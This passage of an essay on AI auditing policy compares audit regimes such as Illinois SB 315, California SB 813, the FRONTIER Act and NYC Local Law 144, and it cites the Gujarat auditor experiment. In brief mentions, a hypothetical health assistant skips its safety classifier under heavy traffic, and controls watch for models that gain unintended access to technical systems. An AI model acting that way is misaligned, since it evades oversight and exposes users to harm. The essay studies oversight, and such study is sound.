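The Commission approved the cuts on 25 March 2026. According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the Commission kept the team inspections but made them smaller and reduced them to one every three years. It also allowed staff to increase inspections again if safety declines significantly.

The plants had a good record when inspectors were spending about 2,000 hours a year at each site, so that record is weak evidence of how they will perform with roughly 1,250 hours. An industry-wide average can also look good while one plant performs badly, and King acknowledges that the fall in accident precursors doesn't measure the performance of any particular reactor.

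Inspection findings can also fall because inspectors are inspecting less. The number of minor findings was lowest in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose afterwards. So if findings fall after the 2026 cuts, that won't show that the cuts were safe. Crowell asked staff to specify in advance what results would indicate that the changes had made oversight worse. The Commission ordered several reviews, but its decision doesn't mention such criteria.

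An auditor can reasonably reward good results with lighter checks if the outcomes would still reveal a decline before it did much damage. For example, after a good year the auditor could have doctors read the health assistant's flagged conversations every quarter instead of every month, which would save about 290 hours of reading a year. If the average then rose from 800 dangerous answers a month to 1,300, the auditor would typically notice about a month later than under the monthly schedule, and users would receive about 500 additional dangerous answers. The saving might still be worthwhile if such a rise is unlikely.

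There is no similar argument for dropping the overload test or the staged overdoses at night. The company's samples would probably have been green even if the system skipped the classifier under heavy traffic, so they are no reason to stop checking. The auditor can instead reward the company by being more lenient about faults the company finds and reports itself, as the NRC does. Any reduction in sampling should also end when the company replaces its model or classifier.

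## What audit laws require and who chooses the auditor

The health company has so far let its auditor see whatever the audit needed. Another company could refuse access, hire a more lenient auditor or keep the report to itself. Lawmakers have started to write rules on these matters, mostly for the developers of the largest models. The health company rents its model, so most of these rules would apply to its supplier instead.

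### Illinois

Illinois is the first American state to require annual independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Audits under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) begin in 2028 and apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

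Each of these companies must publish and follow a safety framework, which is its own set of rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. The Act defines a severe risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Act also lists subjects that the framework must address, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects unreleased models from theft, but the company chooses what to promise on each subject.

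The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with this section of the Act, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The assessment must cover the authority of the senior staff who carry out the framework, much as the health company's auditor asked whether the head of safety could really stop an update.

The Act doesn't require the auditor to measure outcomes, such as by counting incidents, measuring a block rate or attacking a safeguard. The auditor also doesn't have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a developer could pass by committing to very little and following through. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, which the audit doesn't have to cover.

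Leaving out harm counts for catastrophes makes sense, because a count of zero would mean very little. Leaving out challenge tests is harder to defend, since they are among the best evidence available for rare harms. A cautious auditor will probably review only the documents, but an ambitious one might run challenge tests anyway, because the audited section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer has announced that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with weapons, an auditor can reasonably argue that checking compliance includes checking that claim.

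The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues think a moderately deep audit costs roughly that much, so the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to buy a good one.

### California

California's SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), the private assessors that Fathom has promoted. Applicants must show their expertise and propose their own benchmarks and methods. Companies do not have to engage an IVO to operate an AI system in California, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

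Legislators changed the bill a great deal before passing it, and shifted the focus of an AI audit from the system's safety to the company's procedures. One earlier version defined an audit as a check of whether a system meets minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. The final version defines it as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law.

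The final law also removed a large reward for companies. Under an early draft, a developer whose certified system hurt someone could have used the certificate as a defence in court. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. The change is sensible because a certificate from a private firm could otherwise deprive victims of compensation even if the firm had missed an obvious fault.

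Intermediate drafts of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also passed. That bill proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. The final text of SB 813 doesn't include this condition.

Weil (2026) reports in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that Connecticut's new law sets up a pilot in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them. A New York State Senate bill would add outside verification of whether developers follow their safety frameworks.

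### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would require two kinds of audit, one much like Illinois's and one more ambitious. The first is a yearly audit of whether "large" developers follow their own safety frameworks. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. An official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not pass with a framework that commits it to almost nothing.

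The second applies to "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that there are roughly five. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate, in addition to the yearly compliance audit. Under the text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the IVO would report at least every six months. If it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, for instance because a model had gained new abilities, it would have seven days to file a new report. This resembles Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that audit conclusions expire.

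The safeguards pass if they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Of the American proposals for frontier models, this comes closest to a standard for results. But the bill doesn't explain how to weigh new medicines against a small chance of a pandemic, and two competent IVOs could easily disagree. Each would propose its own methods when it applied for a licence.

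The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Commerce official may raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, those models could fall outside the law.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that a combined package might get a vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins. OpenAI supports the requirement for outside audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require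 independent audits of AI models*.

The July text would stop states from imposing their own audit duties on frontier developers, and the sponsors' summary names the Illinois law as one of its targets. On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would leave stronger state laws in force and let officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the revision's full text had not been published.

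### The White House deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary one-page accord. The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", and Trump described the standards as "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The layers are controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and a review by the board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the controls should monitor risks such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access to technical systems.

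On 3 December the companies agreed to deadlines, which the accord had lacked. By 31 December 2026 each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety".

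Under these dates, the auditors may start work a month before there are standards for them to check. The companies will write those standards themselves. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, points out that the auditors' work itself has no deadline. A company could therefore meet its commitment by signing a contract.

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him saying the government won't "just sit around and wait" for companies to report that they have done the work. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which Brundage founded, wants audits to be mandatory for all frontier developers, according to Associated Press' *Beyond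 Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### Outside evaluators in Europe

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, relies more on testing. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate those models for severe risks, in addition to running their own tests.

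The code lets a developer skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one it has already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. (The code suggests a public call open for 20 working days.) The second exception is understandable while there are few evaluators, but it gives developers a reason to set a very high bar for who counts as qualified.

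An evaluator under the code attacks and measures the model, which Illinois doesn't require. But the evaluator doesn't have to check whether staff followed the release procedure all year, which Illinois does require. A developer that had to satisfy both would get close to the combination of checks that the health company needed to audit for fatal answers, but it still wouldn't get any measurement of harm in everyday use.

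### New York City's single statistic

New York City took nearly the opposite approach from Illinois. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit consists mainly of one statistic, the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the software selects divided by the share for the group it selects most often. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

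This is outcome evidence, and anybody can understand it. But the law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a terrible result and keep using the software. The auditor also doesn't have to examine whether the software accurately predicts who will do the job well.

A ratio can improve when everyone is worse off. Suppose a similar law covered the health assistant, which passes 90% of overdose conversations in English to a human but only 72% of those in Spanish:

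72% ÷ 90% = 0.80

If an update then makes the assistant worse at recognising overdoses in English, so that it passes on only 75% of them, the ratio becomes

72% ÷ 75% = 0.96.

The published figure looks much better, although Spanish speakers are no safer and English speakers are in more danger. The auditor should publish the two percentages as well as the ratio.

The larger problem with Local Law 144 was that few employers published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. An employer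 that gets a bad audit result also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Job applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so a regulator that waits for complaints will hear of very few violations.

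New York City barely tested an outcome statistic under Local Law 144, so the law's record doesn't show that such statistics are useless. It does show that an audit law needs a clear rule for who must be audited and a regulator that looks for missing reports. Illinois's rule is clearer because it uses revenue and computing power, which a company can't easily reinterpret.

### Access, publication and payment

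In all of these regimes the company chooses its own auditor. They differ more in what the auditor may see and what the public learns.

| Regime | Access for the auditor | What outsiders see |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | All materials "reasonably necessary"; the company may forbid notes and copies | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The same, plus staff and systems | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |
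| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Unredacted materials, staff and systems; the report must describe any material limits | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days; federal officials can see everything |
| California SB 813 | No guarantee | Nothing about individual audits |
| White House accord | Not specified in the December commitments | No publication among the December commitments |
| EU code | Enough access, information and time to test the model | Summaries, where publication helps to assess or reduce risks |
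| Local Law 144 | Hiring data from the employer or the software's vendor | Selection rates and impact ratios |

Illinois guarantees auditors access to "materials" but doesn't mention interviews or live systems. An auditor limited to materials might never find out that the person who signs the test results doesn't read them. Even the state's Attorney General receives only a copy of the audit report that the company has redacted. The company must describe and justify what it removes, but officials would struggle to dispute a redaction without seeing the original text. The federal bill fixes this for IVO reports by sending them to the Commerce official and the company at the same time.

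Illinois and the federal bill both forbid the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and both forbid fees that depend on the audit's result. But neither can stop an auditor from hoping to be rehired the next year.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which had long required polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions every year. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed the rules for some of these factories over two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

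They worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 factories. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

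Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied.

The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is one of the few studies in which better auditing improved the outcome itself. The factories presumably cleaned up because an honest report could lead the regulator to punish them, so the same reform might achieve little where nobody acts on the findings.

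Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the rules mattered more than the auditors' characters. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A legislature that copied only the random assignment might not get the same result.

A rough calculation for the health company shows why the parts work together. Suppose the auditor has found 1,300 dangerous answers in a month, which breaks the company's promise, and knows that an honest report carries a 50% chance of losing future work worth $2 million. Honesty then costs the auditor an average of

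0.5 × $2 million = $1 million.

The auditor could instead report 800 and risk a licence worth $10 million. If there is a 5% chance that somebody finds out, the average cost is

0.05 × $10 million = $500,000,

so a dishonest auditor comes out ahead. If the regulator has other doctors regrade the samples from one audit in five, and they always notice a false count, the average cost of lying rises to $2 million. If the regulator also assigns the auditors, an honest report no longer costs the auditor any work.

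Audit findings are harder to recheck when the harm is rare. In Gujarat, a second team could check a reading by putting another instrument in the same chimney. If an AI system hasn't yet given a fatal answer, there is no outcome to measure again, so a second team would have to repeat the challenge tests and draw its own sample of release records. The FRONTIER Act would allow something like this, since the Commerce official could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an IVO's findings, but the bill doesn't set a minimum number of these checks.

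Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors. Few exist for frontier AI, and developers are nervous about giving any of them access. A regulator could let each developer strike one name from a list of qualified auditors for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest, and then choose at random from the rest.

### The comparison with credit ratings

Critics of IVOs often compare them to the agencies that rated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

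Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that IVOs would face the same pressure. Developers would look for the most lenient verifier, so the competition meant to improve verifiers would make them worse. A small market could increase the pressure. If only about five developers need an IVO, a verifier that loses one of them could lose a fifth of the whole market.

Supporters reply that the government would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. The FRONTIER Act would require revocation if models that an IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Fathom (2026) describes the result as a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill would also require a yearly report to Congress on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry.

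Weil answers that the reason for using private verifiers is that the government lacks expertise, and it would need that same expertise to catch lenient ones. This objection is good but goes too far, because a regulator that repeats one audit in five needs people as skilled as the auditors, but far fewer of them.

The threat of losing a licence still does little to deter auditors from lying about the risk of rare catastrophes. In the earlier calculation, an auditor with a $10 million licence lost $500,000 on average by lying, because the lie had a 5% chance of being discovered. If a false assurance about biological weapons had a one in 1,000 chance of being discovered, the average loss would be only $10,000. Fathom wants verifiers to answer for real-world outcomes, but catastrophes like this would almost never occur, so the regulator would have to repeat audits to catch bad work.

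The federal bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. But the worst penalty for an IVO that was merely careless would be losing its licence.

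### Liability insurance as an alternative

Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance and having insurers do the verifying. Insurers have a financial reason to assess a developer's risk accurately, because they pay the claims if they underestimate it and lose the customer if they overestimate it. One of Weil's models is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which checked Waymo's crash record. Car insurers fund it because they want accurate information about risk.

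Supporters of IVOs often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products and is paid by their manufacturers. Weil points out that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. He adds that a toaster's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to want a serious test. By contrast, much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought the product.

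Insurance would suit the health assistant's more common harms. Suppose one dangerous answer in 100 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $20,000. At 800 dangerous answers a month, the insurer pays

800 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $160,000 a month.

At 1,300 it pays $260,000. An insurer that accepted a false count of 800 would lose $1.2 million a year, so it would have good reason to pay for an independent sample.

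Insurers mostly lose this incentive when the risk is a catastrophe. If an AI disaster that would do $1 trillion in damage has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the average damage is $100 million a year. But an insurer with $10 billion can pay only that much, so its own average loss is $1 million a year, and the premium will reflect about 1% of the danger. Weil accepts that insurers would have no more at stake than a paid auditor for these risks. He would require insurers to disclose their assessments of them and make insurers liable for false ones, and he would keep some direct public oversight.

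He also suggests that courts award punitive damages for near misses, in proportion to the catastrophe that nearly happened. These damages would give developers a financial reason to care about events common enough to observe. They could also give developers a reason to hide near misses, so the policy would work best with strong protection for employees who report them.

Weil argues, against sceptics, that insurers can set a price without a history of losses. They did so for satellite launches, and they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors that had never melted down. The nuclear example partly counts against him, because in 1957 private insurers offered only about $60 million of cover per reactor, and Congress had to promise up to $500 million more while capping what victims could claim.

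Insurance depends on measured outcomes, so it has the same limits as other outcome evidence. An insurer pays only when somebody notices the harm, traces it to the AI system and proves it in court. Insurers could usefully replace the company as the auditor's client for ordinary harms, but the case for having them replace public oversight of catastrophic harms is weak.

### When a public body should do the audit

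Governments can also audit AI systems themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein, Gandhi, Kriecherbauer and colleagues studied nine existing audit regimes to work out when governments should do this. They conclude that the best division of work between public and private auditors depends on how dangerous the technology is, how sensitive the information is and how much it costs to verify a company's claims.

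Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most dangerous tests of advanced AI, for three reasons. An auditor who checks whether a model can help design a pathogen may need secret knowledge about weapons, and the results could help an attacker. Such tests also often require access to the inside of the model, which a company may be more willing to give to a government than to a firm that also works for its competitors.

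They think private auditors, under public oversight, may be more efficient for auditing governance and security, and for tests that only send queries to a model. Other industries already have many firms that check whether staff followed a procedure. By this reasoning, the health company could have a private auditor, because paracetamol doses aren't secret and many doctors can recognise a lethal one.

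Public audits need money and staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to go further and has proposed federal charters for AI companies, according to Broadband Breakfast. Under the charters, high-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release, and inspectors could order emergency shutdowns.

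A public auditor doesn't depend on the company for fees, but it has other reasons to be lenient. The Associated Press reports that Trump regards the AI industry as an engine of the stock market and has resisted measures that might hinder it. An agency under such a president may hesitate to fail a leading developer. Inspectors can also become too trusting. At Davis-Besse, a public regulator had thought well of a nuclear plant that had a hole in its reactor lid. A published audit by a private firm might be more useful than a government audit kept confidential.

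The arrangement that worked in Gujarat falls between the two. Private auditors do the audits, and a public body assigns them, pays them and repeats some of their work. Illinois could adopt this arrangement without a new source of money, because SB 315 already charges large developers for the cost of administering the Act. The state could add the auditors' fees to that charge and choose the auditors itself.
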